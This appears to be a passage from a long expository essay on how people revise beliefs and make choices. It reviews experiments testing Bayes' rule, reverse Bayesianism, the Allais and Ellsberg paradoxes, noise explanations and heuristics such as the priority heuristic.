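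Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler apply the same test to markets at different times before the outcome. They use over five million bets on more than 20,000 sporting events, and over four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. News that arrives long before the outcome usually reveals little about it, and late news reveals more. In both markets, prices moved too much early on and too little near the end, as expected if traders overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. For the options, the change from too much movement to too little came about two weeks before expiry. Prices also reflect how much traders dislike risk, so they are less direct evidence about belief than the experiment's results.

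### Expectations about wages

People's beliefs about their own pay fail the test by far more. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) study 2,459 people who answered at least two rounds, four months apart, of a nationally representative American survey from March 2015 to November 2019. Each person estimated the best job offer they might receive in the next four months and assigned probabilities to ranges around that figure. On average, movement was 518 per cent of the fall in uncertainty.

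According to Brown and Chan's simulations, errors in recording people's beliefs are unlikely to account for all of this. Conlon and colleagues had earlier found overreaction in the same survey, using a different method. For each extra dollar in a job offer, people raised their expectations by 47 cents, whereas Bayesian updating would have raised them by 16 cents. That estimate assumes that job offers are the only evidence people receive and that their beliefs follow a bell curve. Brown and Chan's test doesn't require either assumption.

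It requires people's prospects to stay fairly stable, because each round of the survey asks about a different four months. Brown and Chan exclude people who moved to another state for this reason, but someone whose employer ran into trouble might also have had good reason to make a large revision. The answers may also be less considered than a professional forecaster's. In the first round, only 521 of the 2,459 people had received an offer in the previous four months, and at least 1,606 were not looking for a job.

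So the survey shows that people don't typically follow Bayes' rule with correct beliefs about their prospects and the evidence. It doesn't show whether they depart from the rule, hold incorrect beliefs, or both. Brown and Chan note that people who start with incorrect beliefs can fail the test even if they are Bayesian. A job-seeker who misjudges how much one offer reveals needs different advice from one who forgets what earlier offers revealed.

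### Good news and bad news

Bayes' rule applies in the same way to welcome and unwelcome evidence. Many psychologists have found that people respond more to good news than to bad, but Benjamin calls the results from experimental economics "muddy".

Barron tested this with money. Participants faced two urns, one with five blue balls and three red ones and the other with the numbers reversed. They were told the chance that each urn was in use, which ranged from one sixth to five sixths, and then saw five draws from the urn in use. Everyone did this for five different starting chances, reporting the probability that a given urn was in use before the first draw and after every draw, for 30 reports each. For some participants, one urn was worth £10 and the other 10 pence, while for others both were worth 10 pence.

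This design lets Barron compare people who start with the same belief and see the same ball, where the ball is good news for only one of them. Barron found no sign that they responded differently. Someone who stands to gain £10 from one urn might understate its probability as insurance, so that they would earn more for accuracy if it turned out to be the other urn. Barron measured this tendency separately and corrected for it.

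Average responses were close to Bayes' rule, although individuals differed widely. The average fits the experiment on weak and strong signals, because each draw pointed to the right urn with probability 5/8 (0.625), close to the 0.64 at which people switch from overreacting to underreacting.

Other studies do find an asymmetry. In the experiment in Kozakiewicz (2024), *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, people responded very differently to positive and negative feedback, apparently because of how the feedback made them feel. In Brown and Chan's survey, people revised their wage expectations more after offers that were higher than they had expected. People may resist bad news when it is about themselves, but not when only money depends on it. Barron's experiment can't test this, because the news was about which urn was in use, not about the participants.

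Whether an asymmetry violates Bayes' rule depends on the setting. In an experiment like Barron's, it would be a clear violation, because the evidence is equally informative whatever the prizes. It is less clearly a violation in the survey, where the questions are about the best offer a person might receive. A high offer may reveal more about that than a low one, which could be followed by better offers.

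### Choosing among models

In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) study people who have two conflicting accounts of the same evidence. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a jam and sees an electronic sign that is either lit or dark. Two models of the sign each have a 50 per cent chance of being correct. In the first, the sign is lit in 90 per cent of jams and on 40 per cent of clear mornings. In the second, it is dark in 90 per cent of jams and on 40 per cent of clear mornings.

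If the sign is lit, the first model gives a jam a probability of 0.69 and the second gives it 0.14. The lit sign was also more likely under the first model (0.65) than under the second (0.35), so a Bayesian weights the two predictions by these probabilities and gets 0.65 × 0.69 + 0.35 × 0.14 = 0.5. If the sign is dark, the two models' probabilities are swapped and the answer is the same.

| Rule | Jam if lit | Jam if dark | Share of answers in the experiment |
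|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the model that fits best | 0.69 | 0.69 | One third |
| Average the models with their original weights | 0.42 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Use only the model that fits worst | 0.14 | 0.14 | 12% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8% |

The last column comes from a similar task with balls and urns. Aina and Schneider told participants what each model predicted after the signal, so participants only had to decide how to combine the predictions. Each participant did seven such tasks, and over 40 per cent of participants used the same rule in all seven. Those who picked the worst-fitting model seem mostly to have been trying to pick the best-fitting one.

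The most common rule resembles Ortoleva's because people use one model at a time and choose the one that best predicted the evidence. If the models start with equal weights, Ortoleva's agent would choose the same one after rejecting its old model. Ortoleva's agent also keeps its old model until something improbable happens, but the experiment doesn't test this because participants had no established model.

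In the example, a commuter who uses the best-fitting model becomes more confident of a jam whether the sign is lit or dark, which violates the martingale property. Aina and Schneider could check for this because participants sometimes saw the same pair of models twice with different signals. In half of these cases, both of the person's answers were above the starting probability or both were below it. Participants knew that one of the two signals had to occur, so expecting a third signal can't explain their answers, as it could for the commuters in Molavi's example. These answers violate Bayes' rule even if participants were mistaken about how often each signal occurs.

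Participants still favoured the best-fitting model when they weren't given odds for the two models, when both models made predictions in the same direction, and when they had to make an effort to see the predictions. In one variation, participants could have chosen the right answer from the list because a third model made the same prediction as Bayes' rule, but the best-fitting model was still the most popular choice.

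Models of cause and effect may be harder to compare because there can be many of them. According to Halpern and colleagues, there is good evidence that people's beliefs about causes roughly follow Bayes' rule in simple experiments, within the limits of what they can compute. Bramley and colleagues (2017) argue that when there are too many possible models to consider at once, people keep a single hypothesis about the whole system and change small parts of it. Someone might add a cause they had left out, or reverse which of two variables they think causes the other.

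A person who is certain of one hypothesis can't move to another by conditioning, so such a change breaks Bayes' rule. Mistaken beliefs about the evidence wouldn't explain the change, but the person may be less certain than holding a single hypothesis suggests. Halpern and colleagues can still represent the person with reserve beliefs, each of which gives all its probability to one causal model. This describes the changes but doesn't predict the finding that they are small. Predicting that would require each reserve belief to resemble the one it replaces.

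### Events nobody mentioned

In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people follow reverse Bayesianism when something new turns up. In the first experiment, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but the students knew only what they had seen. They estimated the probability of each prize. Then the experimenters revealed a second urn and emptied its 15 balls into the first. These balls all carried the same new prize, which was 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others.

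| | 80 tokens | 190 tokens | New prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original urn | 0.40 | 0.60 | – |
| After adding the new balls | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The correct probabilities of the two old prizes fall by 0.08 and 0.12. Students lowered their estimates by similar amounts, about 0.10 and 0.13 in most groups.

The experiment had to surprise people without lying to them. The experimenters told half of the groups that the urn contained exactly two prizes. This was true at the time, and the draw for these groups' first payment took place before the urn changed. The other groups knew that the experimenters might add new balls, and the surprise affected their first payment.

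On average, the students kept the ratio between the old prizes. The average change was between −0.04 and 0.02 in all four groups, compared with a true ratio of 0.67. About a fifth of the students kept their ratio exactly the same, and most of the others changed it slightly. In one group, which knew that new balls might arrive and then saw the high prize, 61 students changed the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other. The changes were small, but the split is too lopsided to be chance. Students who did better on a reasoning test were no closer to the rule.

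This result is consistent with both reverse Bayesianism and Bayes' rule. The students also learned that the new balls carried none of the old prizes, so the number of old balls could not have changed. A Bayesian who had foreseen the second urn would have kept the same ratio. The experiment therefore doesn't test the cases that Steele and Stefánsson use against reverse Bayesianism, in which a new possibility is evidence about the old ones.

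### Expecting the unexpected

The students' estimates did not have to add up to 1, so anyone who expected an unseen prize could leave some probability unassigned. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students left none unassigned and only 10 left some. After the surprise, 44 left some. Most people seem not to allow for what they haven't seen, even after an event that ought to remind them to.

The prices students would accept for a draw from the urn are harder to reconcile with this. Those who knew that new balls might arrive asked for about 135 to 138 tokens at first, whereas those who expected only two prizes asked for about 110. Becker and colleagues suggest that the unknown inspires more hope than fear. If so, these students were allowing for new prizes even though their estimates left no room for any, much as a patient's choices can reveal a concern about unknown side effects. But people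 also tend to ask for more when a prospect is more uncertain, so the higher prices are weak evidence of hope.

The second experiment measured beliefs about unseen outcomes directly. In it, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew 30 times from each of four virtual urns of coloured marbles. After every draw, they gave a probability for each colour they had seen and for "any other" colour. They lowered the probability of "any other" colour as they drew more marbles and as they saw more colours, but about a third still expected a new colour after the last draw. The question may have suggested this possibility, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

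When a third or fourth colour appeared, the ratios between students' estimates for the old colours again stayed the same on average, partly because some students left their estimates unchanged. In one urn, 75 of 169 students kept their ratio exactly constant when the third colour appeared, and 46 of those 75 had not changed any of their estimates.

The students also gave the new colour and the remaining unseen colours a higher total probability than they had given all unseen colours just before. Becker and colleagues regard this as a known bias, in which a possibility seems more likely once people split it into parts. Some increase would be reasonable, however, because drawing a green marble is evidence that the urn contains green marbles. The total for new colours also rises after such a draw in Schipper's formula.

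Both experiments have the same weakness, since someone who ignores the old colours will also keep the ratio between them the same. Becker (2023) makes this point in the registration of a follow-up experiment, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*. In the follow-up, 241 people drew 40 times from each of three virtual urns whose contents might change partway through. Participants knew that the change became possible after 30 draws from the first urn, 20 from the second and 10 from the third. About half also knew that the new urn would contain five equally likely colours.

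According to Becker and colleagues, people eventually overhaul their model and adopt a completely different view of the probabilities when they have reason to think that the old urn may be gone. So the stable ratios in the earlier experiments were not just a habit. People keep the old ratios when they can see that the old urn is still part of the new one.

Giving up old estimates doesn't break Bayes' rule. Suppose someone has seen only two colours and thinks a new one has a 2 per cent chance of appearing if the urn hasn't changed. If the urn has changed and now has five colours, including the old two, the chance is 60 per cent. A single marble of a new colour then multiplies the odds of a change by 30. A Bayesian whose prior allowed for the change would therefore overhaul their estimates too, as the commuter does after concluding that roadworks have started. Ortoleva's agent would also switch,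 but all at once. Telling them apart would require tracking each person's estimates from draw to draw, because an average over many people who switch at different moments can look as gradual as conditioning.

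## Human choices that changing beliefs do not explain

People who misjudge evidence may still choose the best option given what they believe. One prior and one utility function are enough to explain many changes of mind.

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) describes an undergraduate who picks classes and internships without knowing what job she will end up in. Suppose a job in finance is worth 6 to her. A job in tech is worth 10 if she is good at it and nothing if she isn't, and she thinks the chances are even. If she had to decide now, she would choose finance, because tech is worth only 5 on average. But a summer internship would show her whether she is good at tech before she chooses, which would raise her average to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. She should therefore give up anything worth less than 2, such as higher pay from another summer job, to take the internship.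 If it goes well, she will drop her plan to work in finance, while a classmate with the same aims whose internship goes badly will stick to that plan.

Other choices are harder to explain, because people make them one after another without learning anything in between.

### Allais's two choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that many people make in a way no expected utility maximiser would. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) gives the standard figures. The first choice is between A, $1 million for certain, and B, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and D, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose A and D.

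Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents a similar problem as a draw from an urn. With 100 balls in the urn, Allais's options look like this.

| | 1 ball | 10 balls | 89 balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | 0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
| D | 0 | $5 million | 0 |

In each choice, both options pay the same on the 89 balls, so those balls drop out of the comparison. Writing u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three prizes, someone who chooses A over B must have

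0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and someone who chooses D over C must have

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

No utility function is consistent with both choices. If we set u(0) to 0, the first choice requires $5 million to have less than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million, and the second requires it to have more than 1.1 times.

Different beliefs about the urn don't explain choosing both A and D, as long as the person uses the same beliefs for both choices. Suppose someone values $5 million at 1.3 and $1 million at 1. They distrust the experimenter, so they give the single ball a chance of 5 per cent and the 89 balls a chance of 85 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for the other 10 balls. B is then worth 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.85 = 0.98, so they choose A. But C is worth 0.15 and D only 0.13, so they also choose C. To choose D, they would have to believe the stated chances in the second question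 after disbelieving them in the first.

Some people may do this when they see the options as separate lotteries instead of as one draw. In prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice, people give small chances more weight than the stated figures warrant. Schwarz points out that these weights guide choices as probabilities do, so we can read them as beliefs that differ from the stated chances. People's weights tend to be closer to the true chances when they have seen how often the event happens than when they have only been told a number. This suggests that the weights are off partly because people disbelieve the number or don't grasp it well.

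### Whether noise explains the pattern

Kahneman and Tversky found a related pattern, which economists call the common ratio effect. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so an expected utility maximiser would take the $3,000 option both times or neither time.

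The disbelief needed here can be very small. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) finds that shifting the probabilities by 0.02 is enough to reconcile such choices with an approximate independence axiom. For example, someone for whom $4,000 is worth 1.22 times as much as $3,000 would make both choices if they took the 25 per cent chance to be 24 per cent.

The pattern may also come from carelessness. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) gives the example of someone who prefers a 90 per cent chance of $30 to a certain $10 by 2.8 units of utility. Random errors of up to one unit in the value of each option never change this choice. When both chances are divided by four, the margin falls to 0.7 units, and errors make the person pick the $10 option 21 per cent of the time. Someone who preferred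 the safe option by the same margin would always take it in the first choice but only 79 per cent of the time in the second. This would look like the common ratio effect, even though their underlying preferences obey expected utility theory.

In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues used this argument to question decades of experiments. They asked people what sum of money would be as good as each gamble, and found no systematic common ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that this method is also flawed, because random errors can shift the average answers of expected utility maximisers to almost any value. They recommend counting the effect only when most people pick the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Under a wide range of assumptions about errors, noise alone doesn't produce such a reversal.

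By this standard, 41 per cent of 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, both figures are 10 per cent. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of the difference to the sums of money and the probabilities that experimenters choose. The effect is therefore real, but researchers have mostly tested for it with sums and probabilities that tend to produce it.

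Random variation in tastes doesn't explain it either. Whatever utilities a person has at a given moment, u(3,000) exceeds 0.8 × u(4,000) exactly when 0.25 × u(3,000) exceeds 0.20 × u(4,000). If the utilities vary in the same way during both choices, the person will take the $3,000 option equally often in each.

### Regret, risk and fairness

Another way to save expected utility theory is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who ends up with nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than someone who ends up with nothing after choosing D. If the first outcome is worth −3 instead of 0, B is worth 0.13 + 0.89 − 0.03 = 0.99 and the person chooses A, while D still beats C. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) formalises this idea for the common ratio effect. If an outcome includes what the person would have received from the other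 option, the usual choices no longer violate the independence axiom.

Regret can't be the whole explanation. Schwarz imagines someone near the end of their life whose children will receive the money without knowing about the gamble. This person might still choose the safe million because they don't want to take an avoidable risk. Schwarz would include that in the outcome too.

He discusses a similar case from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child. If only who gets the treat matters, the coin toss is worth an average of the two outcomes, whatever she believes about the coin, so it can't be better than both. Her preference makes sense only if she also values a fair procedure.

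The preference is reasonable, so it would be odd to exclude fairness from what people can want. But including it makes utility harder to measure. Von Neumann's method measures the utility of an outcome by comparing it with a lottery over other outcomes. If one outcome is "the daughter gets the treat without a lottery", it cannot be a prize in any lottery, so the method no longer works. The theory then needs independent evidence of what the person wants.

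### Ellsberg's urn

The 120-ball urn that Galanis uses to test dynamic consistency is a version of a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In Schwarz's version, an urn contains 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue".

Here the person has to supply some of the probabilities, so their beliefs can matter more. But as with Galanis's urn, no single prior fits both preferences, because the first requires the chance of green to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third.

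The choices would fit two different priors if the person believed that there were 60 green balls when answering the first question and 140 when answering the second. This would even be a sensible response to evidence if they suspected the experimenter of filling the urn after choosing the bets, to pay out as little as possible.

An experiment by Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gave participants little reason for this suspicion. One bag contained ten orange and ten green chips, and another contained 20 chips in an unknown mixture. An assistant had filled the second bag beforehand, participants picked their own winning colour, and they could look inside both bags afterwards. Anyone who thought one colour was more common in the second bag could have picked that colour, so the second bag should have been at least as good a bet. But 44 per cent of the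 127 students chose the first bag in all three questions, including one where a win paid $10 from the first bag and $10.50 from the second.

Maxmin expected utility, which judges each bet by its worst case over a set of priors, fits Ellsberg's pattern. If the urn could contain anywhere from 0 to 200 green balls, the worst-case chances of winning are one third for red, zero for green, one third for "red or blue" and two thirds for "green or blue". The set of priors stays the same throughout, but which prior gives the worst case depends on the bet.

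### A new belief for each question

A theorist could drop the set of priors and explain Ellsberg's pattern by saying that people change their minds between questions, but the same explanation would fit almost any other pattern. The theorist could explain each bridge trip by saying that the commuter put the chance of a jam below 0.375, and each tunnel trip by saying that the commuter put it above. Only a choice that is worse in every state, such as a third route that always takes 65 minutes, would count against the theory. Under Molavi's theorem, an observer can explain nearly any beliefs by evidence that the observer didn't see, whereas this proposal doesn't require any evidence.

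To keep the explanation testable, a theorist can require that beliefs change only in response to something the person could treat as evidence. A theorist can also measure how much the person's beliefs would have to change to account for their choices, and reject the explanation if that change is implausibly large.

Echenique and colleagues took the second approach, with the 127 students and 764 members of an American survey panel. They mainly analysed the 501 panel members who used a desktop or laptop computer. In each decision, participants divided 100 tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. In one version, the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 30 determined which account paid. In the other, the paying account depended on whether a simulated share price rose sharply, fell sharply or did neither. The students made 20 decisions in each version, and the panel members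 made 20 in the share-price version only. The value of a token in each account varied between decisions. Participants learned nothing about the chip or the final share price until the end, so they had no news that could change their beliefs.

| Share of participants whose choices fit | Students, share price | Students, bag | Panel, share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function over pairs of payments | 58% | 67% | 44% |
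| A necessary condition for having definite probabilities | 48% | 62% | 40% |
| Expected utility with one prior | 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The first row covers people whose choices never form a cycle. Most of the students passed this test exactly, and those who failed mostly came close. Shrinking budgets by an average of about 2 per cent for the students and about 3 per cent for the panel members would have removed the inconsistencies. Hardly anyone passed the test for expected utility. Allowing for a set of priors, the rule that fits Ellsberg's pattern, accounted for only one more person, so it does little to explain choices in this richer setting.

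An exact test over 20 decisions is demanding, so Echenique and colleagues also measured how far people were from passing. At the best allocation, the probability of an event times the value of an extra dollar in that event is proportional to the price of a dollar there. Doubling the price therefore has the same effect as halving the probability, so we can express someone's distance from the theory as a change in their beliefs. For the average student in the share-price version, the odds of one event against another would have to change by a factor of about 2.5 between some pair of questions, which is like moving from 50 to 71 per cent without any news. For the average panel member, the factor was 2.6.

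About nine in ten students responded to prices in the right direction, tending to put less money on an event when it became more expensive, but they didn't adjust in the way expected utility theory requires. However, the test assumes nobody enjoys risk, so someone who does could fail it and still be maximising expected utility.

### Choices that vary without news

People often choose differently when they face the same problem twice. One explanation is that their attention wanders. A forum post, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, summarises a theory of this kind that Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. Its simplest version, called random subjective expected utility, lets the weight a person gives to each event vary from trial to trial.

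In the post's example, option A yields 200 if one event happens and −200 if another does, while option B yields −500 and 500 in the same cases. A is better whenever the weight on the first event exceeds 0.5. If the weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, the person will choose A two thirds of the time. Each choice maximises expected utility given the person's weights at that moment, but the weights don't change by conditioning, since the person has learned nothing.

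A later version explains why thinking for longer matters. In an example, the person imagines one event at a time, and thinks of the first event 60 per cent of the time. Each thought of that event favours A by 700, and every other thought favours B by 700. If they act on the first thought, they choose A 60 per cent of the time. If they wait until one option is three thoughts ahead, the probability that they choose A rises to 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77 per cent. A has the higher expected utility when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so deliberation makes the better choice more likely.

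Varying weights don't explain Ellsberg's pattern unless the question itself affects them. At any moment, the person prefers red to green only if red has more weight, and prefers "green or blue" to "red or blue" only if green has more weight. If 70 per cent of choices in the first question are for red, only 30 per cent in the second should be for "green or blue".

### When beliefs and tastes both drift

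In Duraj's model, a person's beliefs and tastes can change at random over time. The person maximises expected utility in every period and knows how their beliefs and tastes tend to change, but may be wrong about the world.

In one of Duraj's examples, an employer hires more people from one group than from another, although both groups do the job equally well. The employer may have false beliefs about the second group or may dislike hiring from it. Suppose candidates from either group succeed half the time, and a failure by anyone is worth −8 to the employer. A success by someone from the first group is worth 10, so hiring them is worth 1 on average. The employer might turn down candidates from the second group because they think those candidates succeed only 40 per cent of the time, which makes hiring them worth −0.8. Or the employer might know the true figure but value a success by someone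 from that group at only 7, which makes hiring them worth −0.5.

Hiring decisions alone don't distinguish these explanations, but a wider range of choices can. Suppose the employer can pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a candidate from the second group succeeds at a trial task. An employer who values every dollar equally will refuse the ticket if they have the false belief and buy it if they have the dislike. This test requires a dollar to be worth as much to the employer after a success as after a failure. Duraj makes an assumption of this kind, which avoids the problem of the two commuters whose different beliefs led to the same choices.

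Duraj also assumes that the observer sees what happens after each choice and can therefore check the beliefs against the outcomes. Whenever the employer buys a ticket at 60 cents, they must think the candidate's chance of success is at least 60 per cent. If only half of those candidates succeed, the employer's beliefs are wrong.

The same data can help distinguish learning from wandering attention. If people are responding to real evidence, their earlier choices should help predict their later ones, and they should choose an option more often when it is about to pay off. Neither will happen if their attention shifts independently on each trial.

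Changes of taste show up differently in people's choices. While the undergraduate is still learning which career she would enjoy, she values a guaranteed choice between finance and tech more than a guaranteed job in either one. Once she knows she prefers tech, the option of finance has no added value for her. Duraj uses such preferences to compare how quickly people learn their own tastes.

The model explains much changing behaviour, but it excludes possibilities the person hadn't foreseen. It also requires the person to maximise expected utility in every period, so it doesn't explain the patterns of choice that Allais and Ellsberg described.

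### Limits on computation

Schwarz calculates that, without some shortcut, an agent with opinions about just 50 independent propositions would need to store a probability for each of 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion numbers. People don't store that many numbers, and they don't work out the expected utility of every possible next step while walking to a shop.

The standard reply is that expected utility theory specifies which act to choose, not how to find it. Working out the best act takes time and effort, so doing so can be worse than acting at once. Habits and rules of thumb may lead people to the best act more quickly and easily. Schwarz suggests that even Ellsberg's pattern might reflect a useful habit of preferring known chances, which saves people the trouble of estimating unknown ones.

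This reply works when the shortcut leads to the right act, but not when someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You would earn the money by saying "181 and 457", and that answer follows from arithmetic you already know. Probability theory requires you to be as sure of it as you are of that arithmetic, but almost nobody is. Working out the answer later changes your mind without giving you any new evidence about the world, so conditioning can't describe the change.

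People may also fail to see that two descriptions mean the same thing. If 1,000 people are in danger and an act will save exactly 600 of them, participants in experiments like the act better when told that 600 will survive than when told that 400 will die. A likely explanation is that each description draws attention to a different part of the same outcome. Schwarz notes that one could instead attribute to participants a basic desire for options with cheerful descriptions, but most people would deny having such a desire.

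Some shortcuts lead to the choices that violate expected utility theory. Phenomenal World's *Decision Making in a Dynamic World* (2020) describes one, the priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006. A person choosing between two gambles first compares their smallest prizes. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, the person takes the gamble with the better minimum. Otherwise, the person compares the chances of getting the minimum and, if these differ by at least ten percentage points, takes the gamble with the lower chance. If the chances are closer than that, the person takes the gamble with the largest prize.

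In Allais's first choice, the smallest prize is $1 million in one option and nothing in the other. The gap is more than a tenth of the $5 million top prize, so the person takes the certain million. In the second choice, the smallest prize in both options is nothing, and the chances of getting nothing are 89 and 90 per cent. These are too close to matter, so the person chooses the option with the $5 million prize.

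This procedure never multiplies a prize by its probability, so it needs no change of belief between the two questions. It predicts less well when one gamble has a much higher average payoff than the other. In those cases, simply comparing the average payoffs fits people's choices at least as well as the more elaborate theories do.
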